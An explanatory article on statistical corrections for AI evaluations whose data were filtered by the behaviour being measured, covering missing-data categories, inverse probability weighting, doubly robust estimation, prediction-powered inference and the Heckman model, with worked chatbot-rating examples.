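# Correcting AI evaluations whose data were filtered by the behaviour being measured

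## What goes missing from an AI evaluation, and why does the reason matter?

An AI evaluation estimates how well, or how safely, an AI system behaves. An evaluator collects examples of the system's behaviour, scores them and reports an average. The examples may be answers to exam questions, responses to attacks meant to provoke harmful answers, or conversations with real users. Very often they have passed through a filter, which is whatever decides which cases or outcomes reach the evaluator. The filter may be a rule, a model's output, or a choice made by a user or reviewer. Benchmark builders throw out questions that are easy for current models. Red teams, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, keep the prompts that worked. Most users never rate an answer, and annoyed users are overrepresented among those who do. The model also declines to answer some questions.

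In all of these cases, the behaviour under study affects which data remain, so their average can be far from the true value. Statisticians treat this as a missing-data problem. Econometricians and biostatisticians have built tools for it over half a century, mainly for surveys and clinical trials. Which tool works depends more on why the data are missing than on how much is missing.

### 360 ratings and three different chatbots

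Suppose a chatbot has held 10,000 conversations, and users would call 80% of them good if everyone were asked. Every conversation ends with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button. Satisfied users click 2% of the time and dissatisfied users 10%. The operator therefore gets 160 good ratings from the 8,000 good conversations and 200 bad ratings from the 2,000 bad ones, so 44% of the 360 ratings are good.

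These numbers are invented but plausible. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) puts the share of interactions that draw feedback in production systems at 0.5% to 5%, and treats dissatisfied users as typically 1.5 to 6 times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. It also cites a deployment where the raw ratings gave 34% and the corrected figure was 83%. The 83% comes from a correction method, so it shows the size of the adjustment but not its accuracy.

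Could the operator work back from 44% to 80%? The arithmetic is easy enough. Among all conversations the odds of good to bad are 4 to 1. Among the ratings they are 0.8 to 1, which is five times lower, and five is exactly the ratio between the two groups' response rates. An operator who knew that ratio could multiply 0.8 by five and be done. But the ratio is nowhere in the ratings, and other ratios fit them just as well:

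| True quality | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Good ratings | Bad ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 10% | 160 | 200 |
| 44.4% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 160 | 200 |
| 20% | 8% | 2.5% | 160 | 200 |

The middle row describes a mediocre chatbot whose users are all equally likely to leave a rating. The bottom row describes a bad chatbot with a few loyal fans. An operator with only the 360 ratings cannot distinguish either from the good chatbot in the top row. More traffic would not help, because a million conversations would bring 16,000 good ratings and 20,000 bad ones in every row.

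### What the evaluation is trying to estimate

Let the outcome Y be 1 for a good conversation and 0 for a bad one, and let the selection indicator R be 1 if the user left a rating and 0 if not. The operator wants E[Y], the share of good conversations among all 10,000. Averaging the ratings gives E[Y | R = 1], the share of good conversations among the rated ones. The two are equal when R is independent of Y.

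The estimand here is E[Y], the quantity an evaluation is meant to estimate, defined over a stated population of cases. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026) includes the unit and the denominator in the definition, and concludes that once the population is fixed in advance, a different sample changes the estimate and perhaps its bias, but not the estimand.

People often don't say which population a score is meant to describe, and some apparent disagreements about filtered data come from this omission. MMLU-Pro is a harder descendant of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, and its builders removed questions that most of a panel of models could answer. A model's score on MMLU-Pro is a good estimate of its accuracy on the remaining questions, but the filter becomes a problem when a reader treats the score as a measure of accuracy in those subjects generally. Li (2026), in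 *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, argues that any benchmark ranking describes the population that the builders' rules retained. The same ambiguity affects usage logs. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, define a model's value as the average outcome if the whole target population used it. That can differ from the average among people who chose the model, because a reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and then rate it highly.

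With an estimand in hand, one can ask about identification. An estimand is identified if unlimited data of the kind observed, together with the stated assumptions, would fix its value. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, show where it fails by splitting the share of each outcome into two parts:

P(Y = y) = P(Y = y, R = 1) / P(R = 1 | Y = y)

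The numerator comes straight from the data. In the running example it is 1.6% for good conversations (160 of 10,000) and 2.0% for bad ones. The denominator is the response rate of people with that outcome, and to compute it the operator would need to know how many satisfied users stayed silent, which is more or less the original question. Morandi and Viswanathan count it as algebra. If q is the true quality and the two response rates are r₊ and r₋, then

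q · r₊ = 0.016 and (1 − q) · r₋ = 0.020,

which is two equations in three unknowns.

A lack of identification is easy to confuse with a lack of precision, but it may not produce the wide interval that usually signals imprecision. Morandi and Viswanathan simulated biased feedback on a public dataset, using GPT-4 scores as the truth. One of their models assumed that, within a topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users respond equally often. With that assumption the equations have a single solution, but the assumption was false in the simulation. The model's 95% intervals were typically under six percentage points wide, and they missed the true value in all 50 runs. Without such an assumption, the ratings still rule out the extremes, because 160 conversations were certainly good and 200 certainly bad, but they leave a wide range of possible values.

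### Three ways for an outcome to go missing

The standard terms for the causes of missing data go back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the gaps. Before then, according to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), analysts commonly assumed that the gaps were totally random. One of the three terms now in use, "missing completely at random", does not appear in Rubin's paper, as Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) note in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*.

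Outcomes are **missing completely at random (MCAR)** when the chance of observing them does not depend on anything about the case. For example, if an evaluator grades only 500 of 5,000 answers, chosen at random, the missing grades are MCAR. The average over the 500 is noisier than the average over all 5,000, but it is unbiased.

Data lost to technical failures look missing completely at random (MCAR) but often are not. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) classes losses from slow connections, rate limits and safety refusals as MCAR. Rate limits might well strike at random, but a safety refusal depends on the question, and probably on what the answer would have been, so it is not MCAR. Even the plainer failures are worth checking. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, tested whether failed calls and unreadable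 answers were unrelated to features such as the model, subject and difficulty, and concluded that they were not MCAR. Its headline result, the reduction in an error measure between two experimental conditions, is 72.9% if failed runs are left out and 55.5% if each one counts as wrong.

**Missing at random (MAR)** means that whether the evaluator observes an outcome depends only on things recorded for every case. The University of Melbourne's *Missing data* calls the name misleading for anyone who meets it without context. Refusals in a multilingual benchmark could be an example. In *HealMed* (2026), which poses medical questions in nine languages, GPT-4o refused 0.44% of open-ended questions overall, but 1.5% of those in Swahili and 2% of those in Zulu. The language of every question is recorded, so if refusals within each language were unrelated to whether the answer would have been right,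 the missing answers would be MAR. The plain average would then lean slightly towards the languages with fewer refusals, but the evaluator could use the recorded languages to correct it. However, a model may refuse exactly the questions it would have handled worst, and refusal rates by language cannot show whether it does.

Data are **missing not at random (MNAR)** when whether the evaluator observes an outcome depends on the outcome itself, even after accounting for everything recorded. The chatbot with 80% good conversations is an example, because dissatisfaction makes people click. Chen and colleagues describe the same problem in customer service, where whether customers submit a rating depends on the rating they would have given.

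In the table of chatbots, the middle row is MCAR and the other two are MNAR, yet all three produce the same ratings. No test on the ratings alone can therefore show which category applies, so an analyst has to argue for one from knowledge of how the filter works.

The categories also depend on what the evaluator recorded. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, define both MAR and MNAR relative to a set of variables. Imagine that users who had to rephrase their question click more often, and that satisfaction doesn't affect clicking once rephrasing is accounted for. The gaps are MAR if the log includes rephrasings and MNAR if it doesn't. Mathur and colleagues also show that adjusting for every recorded variable can make estimates worse. In their study of changes in sexual identity among people in Stockholm, adding income to the analysis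 pulled the estimated effects towards zero. They recommend adjusting for fully recorded variables that affect either the outcome or its chance of going missing, and leaving out those that are only correlated with either.

One more condition, positivity, requires every kind of case in the target population to have some chance of being observed. The running example meets it, since 2% and 10% are both above zero. The condition would fail if the chatbot's phone app had no rating buttons. The operator would then have no ratings from phone users, however much else it knew about them, and could use website ratings in their place only by assuming that the two groups are alike.

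Positivity can fail even when the gaps are MAR. MMLU-Pro's model filter removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. The gaps would be MAR for an evaluator who had all eight models' results on every question, because removal depended only on those results. But every question that six models solved was removed, so no remaining question has the same record. Li concludes that when a fixed rule always removes certain cases, reweighting the remaining ones cannot correct for their absence.

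### Missing outcomes and missing cases

The chatbot's operator at least knows that 9,640 conversations have no rating, and knows what each was about, how long it ran and when it ended. The absent ratings are called missing outcomes because the operator has a record of each case without its result.

Now suppose the company had kept only the rated conversations to save storage. It would still have the 160 and the 200, but it would have lost the total of 10,000, the overall response rate of 3.6%, and any record of what the users who gave no rating were talking about. The unrated conversations would then be missing cases, and nobody could tell from the data how many there were. Similarly, a folder of 360 successful attacks could come from 400 attempts or from 400,000. When only outcomes are missing, their number is known and limits how far the truth can be from the observed average, but the data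 provide no such limit when whole cases are missing.

Missing cases are common in benchmarks. Li audited ten widely reused benchmarks, mostly from an older generation of machine-learning tasks such as recommending products and predicting links in databases, and tried to recover the population each was drawn from. Li succeeded for seven, whose builders had excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the population. The other three populations could not be recovered. One benchmark was drawn from a 2013 snapshot of the Freebase database that nobody distributes any more, another needs an outside graph of authors, and access to the raw data for the third is subject to the terms of the review site Yelp. MMLU-Pro is an intermediate case. The discarded cases still exist because the original MMLU questions are public, but the panel's votes are unavailable and the release does not separate the questions that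 the models eliminated from those that a later review removed.

### What makes a filter repairable

Knowing the filtering rule matters most, because a known rule can replace an assumption about why data are missing. But the published rule is not always the one that was applied. In Li's audit, five of the ten benchmarks had restrictions that their documentation did not fully describe. The most striking mismatch was in WN18, a benchmark built from the WordNet dictionary, where applying the stated rule gives a list of entries whose overlap with the actual list is 0.149, on a scale where 1 means identical.

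It also matters whether the filter is deterministic or gives every case some chance of getting into the data, which is positivity again. Users who click only 2% of the time make estimation harder, but some of them do click, whereas a threshold excludes every case on one side of it.

It also matters whose outputs the filter acts on. If it acts on the evaluated model's own outputs, selection will usually depend on the outcome, and the gaps are MNAR unless everything the filter used is on record. If it acts on another model's outputs, selection depends on the outcome only through what the two models share, such as difficulty with the same questions. This difference matters when a model that helped choose the questions is later tested on them. Questions it failed were more likely to be included than questions it solved, so, as Li proves, its own vote can never raise its score if the same answers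 are used for voting and scoring.

| Filter | Does the evaluator know the rule? | Certain or by chance? | Whose outputs? | What is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions kept because models failed them | Usually, though the votes may be lost | Certain | Other models', plus the evaluated model's if it voted | Cases, unless the original pool survives |
| Red-team prompts kept because they worked | Rarely | Partly chance, since a prompt can fail once and work the next time | Those of the model under attack, often an older one | Cases |
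| User ratings in logs | No | Chance | The evaluated model's | Outcomes |
| Refusals | Rarely | Near certain on some topics, chance on others | The evaluated model's | Outcomes |
| Transcripts reviewed because a monitor flagged them | Yes, if the threshold is on file | Certain, unless reviewers also sample the rest | The evaluated model's, as scored by the monitor | Outcomes |

The entries describe typical practice, and a particular evaluation may do better or worse. To flag transcripts, a second system (often another model), called a monitor, scores each one for signs of misbehaviour, and human reviewers read those above a threshold. The rule is fully known and every transcript has a score, so the gaps are MAR. But nobody reads the transcripts below the threshold, so positivity fails and the reviewers' findings contain no direct evidence about what the monitor missed.

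Red-team prompts have the opposite weakness. Chance plays some part in which prompts are kept, which ought to help, but the failed attempts are rarely recorded and the rule for keeping a prompt is often just somebody's judgement. Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an observed harm rate can change while the model stays the same, because it also depends on how the testers elicited the behaviour, how they scored it, what threat they had in mind and how they sampled.

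### Running the discarded prompt again

Most of the statistical theory was developed for studies of people, where researchers usually cannot go back and collect the measurements they missed after someone dropped out. A language model can often be given the same prompt again, and if its answers are deterministic, as they are in the benchmark scoring that *Measured or Real?* (2026) describes, the rerun reproduces the lost answer exactly. Discarded test questions may not need a rerun if somebody has kept old results. Li used archived runs to compare the same models' performance on 13,147 original MMLU questions and on the 6,580 of them that MMLU-Pro retained. Evaluators can therefore measure the dropped cases instead of correcting for their absence, provided that the cases still exist and the model is still available.

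Jin and Syrgkanis explain that rerunning logged conversations requires a log of everything that influenced the original answer, including retrieved documents and the results of any tools the model used. Their argument covers only single exchanges in which the model carries nothing over from earlier ones. In a long conversation, the user's next message depends on the model's last answer, so if a rerun produces a different answer, the log contains no user reply to it.

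A rerun also can't recover a person's opinion. In the chatbot example, the operator has all 10,000 answers but doesn't know whether 9,640 of the users were satisfied. Hired graders could read the transcripts, but their judgement of an answer is a different outcome from the user's satisfaction with it. For this reason, Jin and Syrgkanis use reruns only to supply the outputs, and take the scores from a small experiment that assigns models to users at random.

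## When does reweighting the surviving cases remove the bias?

When the missing outcomes are people's opinions, an evaluator can't recover them by rerunning anything, so the ratings that did arrive have to represent those that didn't. Reweighting does this by counting some ratings more than others. If one in fifty conversations of a certain kind gets a rating, each such rating counts fifty times, once for itself and 49 times for similar unrated conversations. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, traces this method, inverse probability weighting (IPW), to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson. IPW removes the bias if rated and unrated conversations of the same kind are equally good on average, but it can leave most of the bias if they are not.

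### The weighted mean

Let X be everything recorded about every conversation, such as its topic, and let π(X) be the probability that a conversation with those features gets a rating. The weighted mean over all N conversations is

(1/N) Σ Rᵢ · Yᵢ / π(Xᵢ).

An unrated conversation has R = 0 and adds nothing to the sum, so its unknown outcome does no harm. If the ratings are missing at random (MAR) given X, then R and Y are independent among conversations with the same X, and two lines show that the weighted mean is unbiased:

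E[R · Y / π(X) | X] = E[R | X] · E[Y | X] / π(X) = E[Y | X]

E[ E[Y | X] ] = E[Y]

The first line uses MAR to split the product, and π(X) then cancels because E[R | X] = π(X). The second line averages over all kinds of conversation. Positivity matters because the formula divides by π(X), so π(X) cannot be zero.

Suppose a chatbot has held 10,000 conversations on two topics. Topic A has 6,000 conversations, 90% of them good, and users rate 2% of the 6,000. Topic B has 4,000 conversations, 50% of them good, and users rate 10% of the 4,000. Within each topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate. The operator gets 120 ratings on topic A, 108 of them good, and 400 on topic B, 200 of them good. The plain average is 308 out of 520, or 59%, although 74% of all conversations are good. Weighting each rating by the inverse of its topic's rating rate, which is 50 for topic A and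 10 for topic B, gives an estimate of 108 × 50 + 200 × 10 = 7,400 good conversations, which matches the true number.

When the features divide the cases into a few groups, as here, the operator can get the same answer more easily by averaging the ratings within each topic and weighting each average by the topic's true share of conversations: 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification. It requires only the size of each group, so it still works if the operator has kept a count of conversations per topic and deleted the rest of the log.

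### When dissatisfied users rate more often within a topic

Now suppose that, within each topic, dissatisfied users are three times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating. Everything else stays the same, including the number of ratings each topic receives.

| | Truth | Good ratings if satisfaction doesn't affect rating | Good ratings if dissatisfied users rate three times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
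| Topic A (120 ratings) | 90% good | 108 | 90 |
| Topic B (400 ratings) | 50% good | 200 | 100 |
| Plain average | 74% | 59% | 37% |
| Weighted by topic | 74% | 74% | 55% |

The weights are still 50 and 10 because they depend only on how many conversations and ratings each topic has. Applying them raises the score from 37% to 55%, which is 19 points too low.

The same thing happens with any recorded features. Without the MAR assumption, the first line of the proof becomes

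E[R · Y / π(X) | X] = E[Y | R = 1, X],

so the weighted mean takes the average quality of the *rated* conversations of each kind and combines these averages in the population's proportions. The true average for each kind also includes the unrated conversations. Subtracting one from the other gives the bias that remains:

E[ (1 − π(X)) · ( E[Y | R = 1, X] − E[Y | R = 0, X] ) ].

The inner bracket is the gap between rated and unrated conversations of the same kind. In topic A, 75% of the rated conversations are good, compared with 90.3% of the unrated ones. In topic B, the figures are 25% and 52.8%. Multiplied by the unrated shares and the topic sizes, these gaps come to 9 and 10 points, which make up the missing 19. Weights built from recorded features therefore correct the mix of cases, but not the difference between observed and unobserved outcomes within each kind of case. Choosing different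 topic weights wouldn't help, because every choice gives a blend of 75% and 25%. Putting 98% of the weight on topic A would give 74%, but the operator couldn't know from the data to choose that weight.

Weights that depend on the outcome would remove the bias. In topic A, satisfied users rate 1.67% of the time, so each good rating should count 60 times. In topic B, they rate 5% of the time, so each should count 20 times. The total is again 90 × 60 + 100 × 20 = 7,400. But we can't estimate those rates from the ratings alone, just as we couldn't use the 360 ratings to tell three very different chatbots apart.

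Morandi and Viswanathan's model assumes that selection is ignorable within a topic, which they call a strong assumption. It is usually impossible to know how wrong this assumption is in a real evaluation, but Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, found a case where they could measure it. They studied tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects the computation behind its answer. Some published analyses of written reasoning keep only the questions that the model answered correctly, which filters on the model's own outputs. Pan and Pan changed one intermediate value in each of a set of arithmetic tasks and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. A program computed the correct answer to every altered task, so they also had outcomes for the tasks that the filter would discard.

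Zhipu's GLM-5.3 responded correctly to the alteration in 50.7% of 1,000 tasks, but in 58.1% of the tasks it had originally answered correctly, so the filter raised its score by 7.4 points. The model was more likely to answer tasks with fewer operations correctly, and it also handled alterations to them better, so the number of operations was an obvious feature to weight by. Weighting by it removed between 23% and 34% of the gap, depending on how Pan and Pan modelled the probability of a correct answer.

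They also divided the gap using an identity that holds for any filter,

E[Y | R = 1] − E[Y] = Cov(Y, R) / P(R = 1),

where the covariance measures how strongly outcome and selection go together. It splits into a part between groups of tasks with the same number of operations and a part within the groups. These came to 3.1 and 4.2 points, so more than half of the gap lay among tasks that the recorded feature treats as alike. The gap was positive for all four models that made any mistakes, ranging from 1.6 to 7.4 points, though for two of them the confidence interval included zero.

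### Adding a model's predictions

IPW makes no use of an unrated conversation beyond counting it. An evaluator could instead train a model to predict the outcome from X, apply it to every conversation and average the predictions, but then any systematic error in the predictions goes straight into the score. Doubly robust estimation combines the two approaches. If m(X) is the predicted outcome, the estimate is

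(1/N) Σ [ m(Xᵢ) + Rᵢ · (Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) / π(Xᵢ) ].

The first term is the average prediction. The second estimates the average prediction error across all conversations by applying inverse probability weights to the errors on the rated ones.

In the first version of the two-topic example, suppose a poor model predicts 70% good for topic A and 40% for topic B. Its average prediction is 58%. The ratings show that it is 20 points too low on topic A and 10 points too low on topic B, so the weighted correction is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 points, and the total is 74%. If the predictions had been right and the weights wrong, the errors would have averaged zero within each topic and the answer would still have been 74%. In general, if the evaluator uses an estimate π̂(X) for the true probability, the bias under MAR for cases with features X is

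( π(X) / π̂(X) − 1 ) · ( E[Y | X] − m(X) ).

The bias is a product of two errors, so it is zero if either the weights or the predictions are right, which is why the method is called "doubly robust".

The name can mislead, because the method doesn't protect against data that are missing not at random (MNAR). The prediction model learns from rated conversations, and the weighted correction uses them too. The estimate converges on E[Y | R = 1, X] averaged over the population if the weights are perfect or if the prediction model fits the ratings perfectly. When dissatisfied users rate three times as often as satisfied users, the estimate converges on 55% in both cases.

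Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which dates from 2023, has become a common way to combine human labels with an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' outputs. The evaluator has the judge grade everything, has people label a subset, and computes

(average judge score on all cases) + (average of human label minus judge score on the labelled cases).

Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) show in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that standard PPI is the doubly robust formula with the same labelling probability for every case. It therefore assumes that labels are missing completely at random (MCAR), a stronger assumption than MAR. In the earlier example with the poor model's predictions, topic B supplies most of the 520 ratings, so the average error over them is 12.3 points instead of 16. PPI therefore gives 70%, while the doubly robust estimate is 74%. Newer variants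 let the labelling probability vary with X, which relaxes the assumption to MAR plus positivity.

With PPI, a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided the evaluator picks the labelled cases at random. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a setup, in which an independent random draw decides which cases people label. Under any other filter, the bias of PPI is the difference between the judge's average error on the labelled cases and its average error on all cases. That difference is small if the judge is very accurate, but it isn't guaranteed to be zero, and the evaluator can't tell from the labels how accurate the judge is on cases that nobody labelled.

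Experiments with complete data support this. Song and colleagues took 46,418 housing records and made expensive homes two, five or ten times as likely to have a recorded price. They estimated how price relates to income, night-time lights and road length, using either the labelled data alone or one of five versions of PPI. Every method was biased, and the bias was generally larger when the selection was stronger.

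Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, ran a similar test on PRISM, a dataset in which people graded every chatbot response they received. They sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. More labels did not reduce the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the truth far less often than they should have. PPI did not fix this either. In this case, a log of rejections would have been enough to correct the bias, because weighting each rejected response by one half undoes the oversampling.

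Even when people's recorded characteristics drive the selection, adjusting with weak predictions may not help. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, had GPT-4o play the participants in three foreign-policy experiments and used its answers to adjust human samples that overrepresented certain groups. Across 120,000 simulated samples, the adjustment moved the estimate in the right direction 53.9% of the time but brought it closer to the full human result only 40.7% of the time. The average error was higher than with the human data alone. There may have been little bias to remove, because the estimates were of differences between experimental conditions, which an unbalanced sample may distort less than an average score.

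### LLM judges and missing annotations

*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct application to AI evaluation. It covers the case where an evaluator has one group's ratings of one set of conversations and wants the average rating that a different group would give to different conversations. Some raters also drop out before finishing. To help predict the missing ratings, an LLM judge is prompted to rate as a "persona", someone of a given age, race and so on.

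They tested this on data where they knew the answer. For PRISM, they drew 1,000 conversations, had GPT-5 generate 50 helpfulness ratings for each, and treated these as the true human ratings. The estimators used ratings mostly from conversations on controversial topics, but the target was ordinary conversations. For DICES, a safety dataset, they used 300 conversations with 25 real human ratings each. In the main comparisons, they produced the persona ratings by adding a controlled amount of error to the true ones. The table gives averages over many levels of selection and persona quality. "Coverage" is how often a 95% interval contained the true value.

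| Method | PRISM error (1–100 scale) | PRISM coverage | DICES error (1–4 scale) | DICES coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| IPW | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| PPI++ (adjusts how far to rely on predictions) | 1.03 | 0% | 0.06 | 1% |
| RePPI (also recalibrates the predictions) | 0.63 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Doubly robust, weights from two separate models | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
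| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

The doubly robust method in the last row did best on both datasets, though its intervals still fell short of 95% coverage on DICES. IPW did worse than no correction. On PRISM it missed by 25 points with intervals less than three points wide, so random noise can't be the main reason. Guerdan and colleagues estimated the weights from numerical summaries of text, which is much harder than counting ratings per topic. Their IPW formula also divides by the number of cases, as Horvitz and Thompson's does, so it shrinks the score if the estimated weights are too small on average. This probably happened here, and dividing by the sum of the weights would have prevented it.

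The method again assumes MAR, meaning that among raters with the same characteristics looking at the same content, whether someone finishes a rating is unrelated to what the rating would have been. This assumption fails if the people most upset by a response skip it and their recorded demographics don't distinguish them from other raters. The method also assumes that the two groups would rate alike once their recorded characteristics match.

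A second complication is that annotation ratings come in clusters, and twenty ratings from one person carry less information than ratings from twenty people. Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025) adapted doubly robust estimation to clustered data in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*. They took the OpenAssistant dataset, which has 81,937 messages in 9,808 branching conversations, and deleted annotations using a rule based on recorded features such as the message's text and language. Averages of the surviving annotations differed from the true averages for quality, creativity, humour and toxicity. The doubly robust estimates were closer. For humour, an interval that treated messages as independent still missed the true average, but a wider interval that allowed for clustering contained it.

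Because Zeng and colleagues wrote the deletion rule themselves, the data were MAR by construction. Their experiment shows that the method works when this assumption holds, but not whether it holds for real users. They also describe a version in which the chance of a rating may depend on the whole conversation so far, including earlier ratings. This covers a user who stops rating after three bad answers, but a user who rates an answer because it is bad still violates the assumption. Allowing for clusters doesn't correct the bias in MNAR data either, because it widens the interval without moving its centre.

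The assumption is safest when the evaluator decides which items people label. Kim proposes a design in which an LLM judge rates every item and people rate a random subset, chosen with probabilities that the evaluator sets. The weights are therefore known, and the estimate stays valid however poor the judge is. A good judge reduces the number of human ratings needed. If its ratings explain 70% of the variance in human ratings, 65 human ratings combined with 2,000 LLM ratings give as precise an estimate as 200 human ratings alone. Validity is no longer guaranteed if reviewers skip some of their assigned items, because the probability of observing a rating then differs from the one the evaluator set.

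### Extreme weights and late features

Weighting reduces precision even when its assumptions hold. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted ratings that would give the same precision. In the two-topic example, the 520 ratings have an effective sample size of 294. Suppose the chatbot also has a third topic with 2,000 conversations and only two ratings. Each gets a weight of 1,000, so the effective sample size falls to 62 and those two ratings determine a sixth of the score. Evaluators often cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate more stable but restores some of the original bias. Doubly robust estimates divide by the same small probabilities, and Zeng and colleagues warn that they too become unstable when some probabilities are near zero.

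Training the prediction model on the same labels that later correct it can also make an estimate look more precise than it is, because the model's errors on those labels are misleadingly small. Song and colleagues found that intervals meant to contain the truth 90% of the time could then contain it only about half the time. The usual remedy is cross-fitting, in which the evaluator splits the labelled data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others.

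A less obvious mistake is to use features created after the filter acted. Some exist only for rated conversations, such as the reason a user picks from a menu after clicking thumbs-down. The operator can't estimate π(X) from these, because X is missing whenever the rating is missing. Others appear in every log but are consequences of the rating. Suppose the chatbot posts an apology after each thumbs-down, and the operator adds "contains an apology" to the features. In the first version of the two-topic example, weighting by topic alone gave exactly the right answer. With the new feature, all 212 conversations containing an apology have a rating, so each of these bad ratings gets a weight of one. All the ratings among the remaining 9,788 conversations are good, so the weighted score is 97.9%.

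## What does the Heckman correction do, and what must be true for it to work?

Weighting leaves a bias when rated and unrated conversations of the same kind differ in quality. The economist James Heckman found a way to estimate that difference from the data. *Sample selection bias as a specification error* (Heckman, 1979) treats selection bias as the bias caused by leaving a relevant variable out of a regression. An analyst who can calculate the missing variable can add it to the regression and remove the bias.

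The classic application is women's wages, which economists observe only for women with jobs. Cook, Lee and Newberger explain in *On identification and estimation of Heckman models* (2021) that women with little schooling who take jobs tend to be those who expect higher pay. Their average pay therefore overstates what women with little schooling could typically earn.

### Two equations with correlated errors

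The model has one equation for the outcome and one for whether the evaluator observes it:

Y = f(X) + ε

R = 1 if g(W) + u > 0, and R = 0 otherwise.

Here f(X) is the average outcome for cases with recorded features X, and ε is everything else that affects the outcome. g(W) is the effect of recorded features W on the chance of observation, and u is everything else that affects that chance. Heckman's model assumes that ε and u are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The standard deviation of ε is σ, and that of u is set to 1. If ρ is zero, the outcomes are missing at random (MAR) and weighting is enough. Otherwise they are missing not at random (MNAR).

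Joint normality lets us write ε as ρσu plus a remainder that is independent of u. The average ε among observed cases is therefore ρσ times their average u. The evaluator observes a case only if u is greater than −g(W), and the average of a standard normal variable above that cutoff is

λ(g) = φ(g) / Φ(g),

where φ is the height of the normal curve and Φ(g) is the probability that the evaluator observes the case. This quantity is called the inverse Mills ratio, and it is Heckman's missing variable:

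E[Y | X, W, R = 1] = f(X) + ρσ · λ(g(W)).

Suppose a company asks users to score a coding assistant from 0 to 100. The true average is 60, the standard deviation is 10 points, and ρ is 0.5 because enthusiastic users are more likely to respond. If half of the users respond, λ is 0.798 and the respondents' average score is 0.5 × 10 × 0.798 = 4.0 points too high. The bias rises to 8.8 points if a tenth respond (λ = 1.755) and to 12.1 points if 2% respond.

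### Estimating the correction

The company doesn't know ρ or σ, but it can estimate their product in two steps. It first fits a probit regression to all cases, with and without scores. This regression uses W to predict the probability of a response, assuming that u is normal, and gives an estimate of λ for every case. The company then regresses the score on X and the estimated λ, using only the cases with scores. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the rest of the equation estimates f(X), the average for everyone. The usual formulas for standard errors are wrong in the second step, partly because λ is an estimate, so the company needs corrected standard errors.

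Now suppose the company shows a rating prompt to a random half of its users. Half of the users who see it respond, and a tenth of the others do. The average scores are 64.0 with the prompt and 68.8 without it. The company chose the groups at random, so they have the same true average, and so selection must explain the 4.8-point gap. The two values of λ differ by 0.957, so ρσ is 4.8 / 0.957, or about 5. Subtracting 5 × 0.798 from 64.0 gives the true average of 60.

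Inverse probability weighting gives a worse estimate here than no correction. The plain average of all the scores is 64.8, because five-sixths of them come from users who saw the prompt. Weighting gives the two groups equal influence, which raises the estimate to 66.4. The bias is largest in the group with the lowest response rate, and that group's scores get the largest weights.

An alternative to the two-step method is to fit both equations at once by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the data most probable. A case without an outcome contributes Φ(−g), the probability that the evaluator would not observe it. A case with an outcome contributes

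(1/σ) · φ(e) · Φ( (g + ρe) / √(1 − ρ²) ), where e = (Y − f(X)) / σ.

The first part is the probability density of the outcome, and the last factor is the probability of observing a case with that outcome. If ρ is positive, a case is more likely to be observed when its outcome is better than its features predict. Maximising the joint likelihood gives more precise estimates than the two-step method when the model is right, but the maximum is hard to find. Cook and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Zuehlke found that several published estimates were not at the true maximum.

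Both methods need W for the unobserved cases, so they can handle cases whose outcomes are missing but not cases that are missing entirely. For example, the probit regression cannot be fitted to a folder of successful red-team prompts, because every case in it has R = 1.

### Pass/fail outcomes

Many AI evaluations record only a pass or a fail. The standard extension to such data, which Cook and colleagues credit to Van de Ven and Van Praag (1981), assumes a hidden continuous score and counts a case as a pass if that score is above zero. The analyst then uses a joint likelihood that covers observed passes, observed fails and unobserved cases.

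When the outcome is pass/fail, the bias is no longer a fixed multiple of λ. If ρ is 0.5 and the evaluator observes half of the cases, a true pass rate of 50% appears as 67%, a bias of 17 points, while a true pass rate of 90% appears as about 97%, a bias of 7 points, although λ is the same in both cases. Adding λ to an ordinary pass/fail regression is therefore not a valid correction, and Mai, Huang and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Robust Classifier under Missing-Not-at-Random Sample Selection Bias* that classifiers may not satisfy the assumptions behind it.

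Mai and colleagues start instead from a method by the economist William Greene, which adds a shared random error to both the selection equation and a logistic regression for the outcome. They object that unlabelled cases do not directly update the outcome equation, so they fill in the missing labels with predictions from a classifier trained on the labelled cases. They prove that this reduces the bias of the training objective if enough labels are missing and other conditions hold. However, the filled-in labels may contain the selection bias the method is meant to correct.

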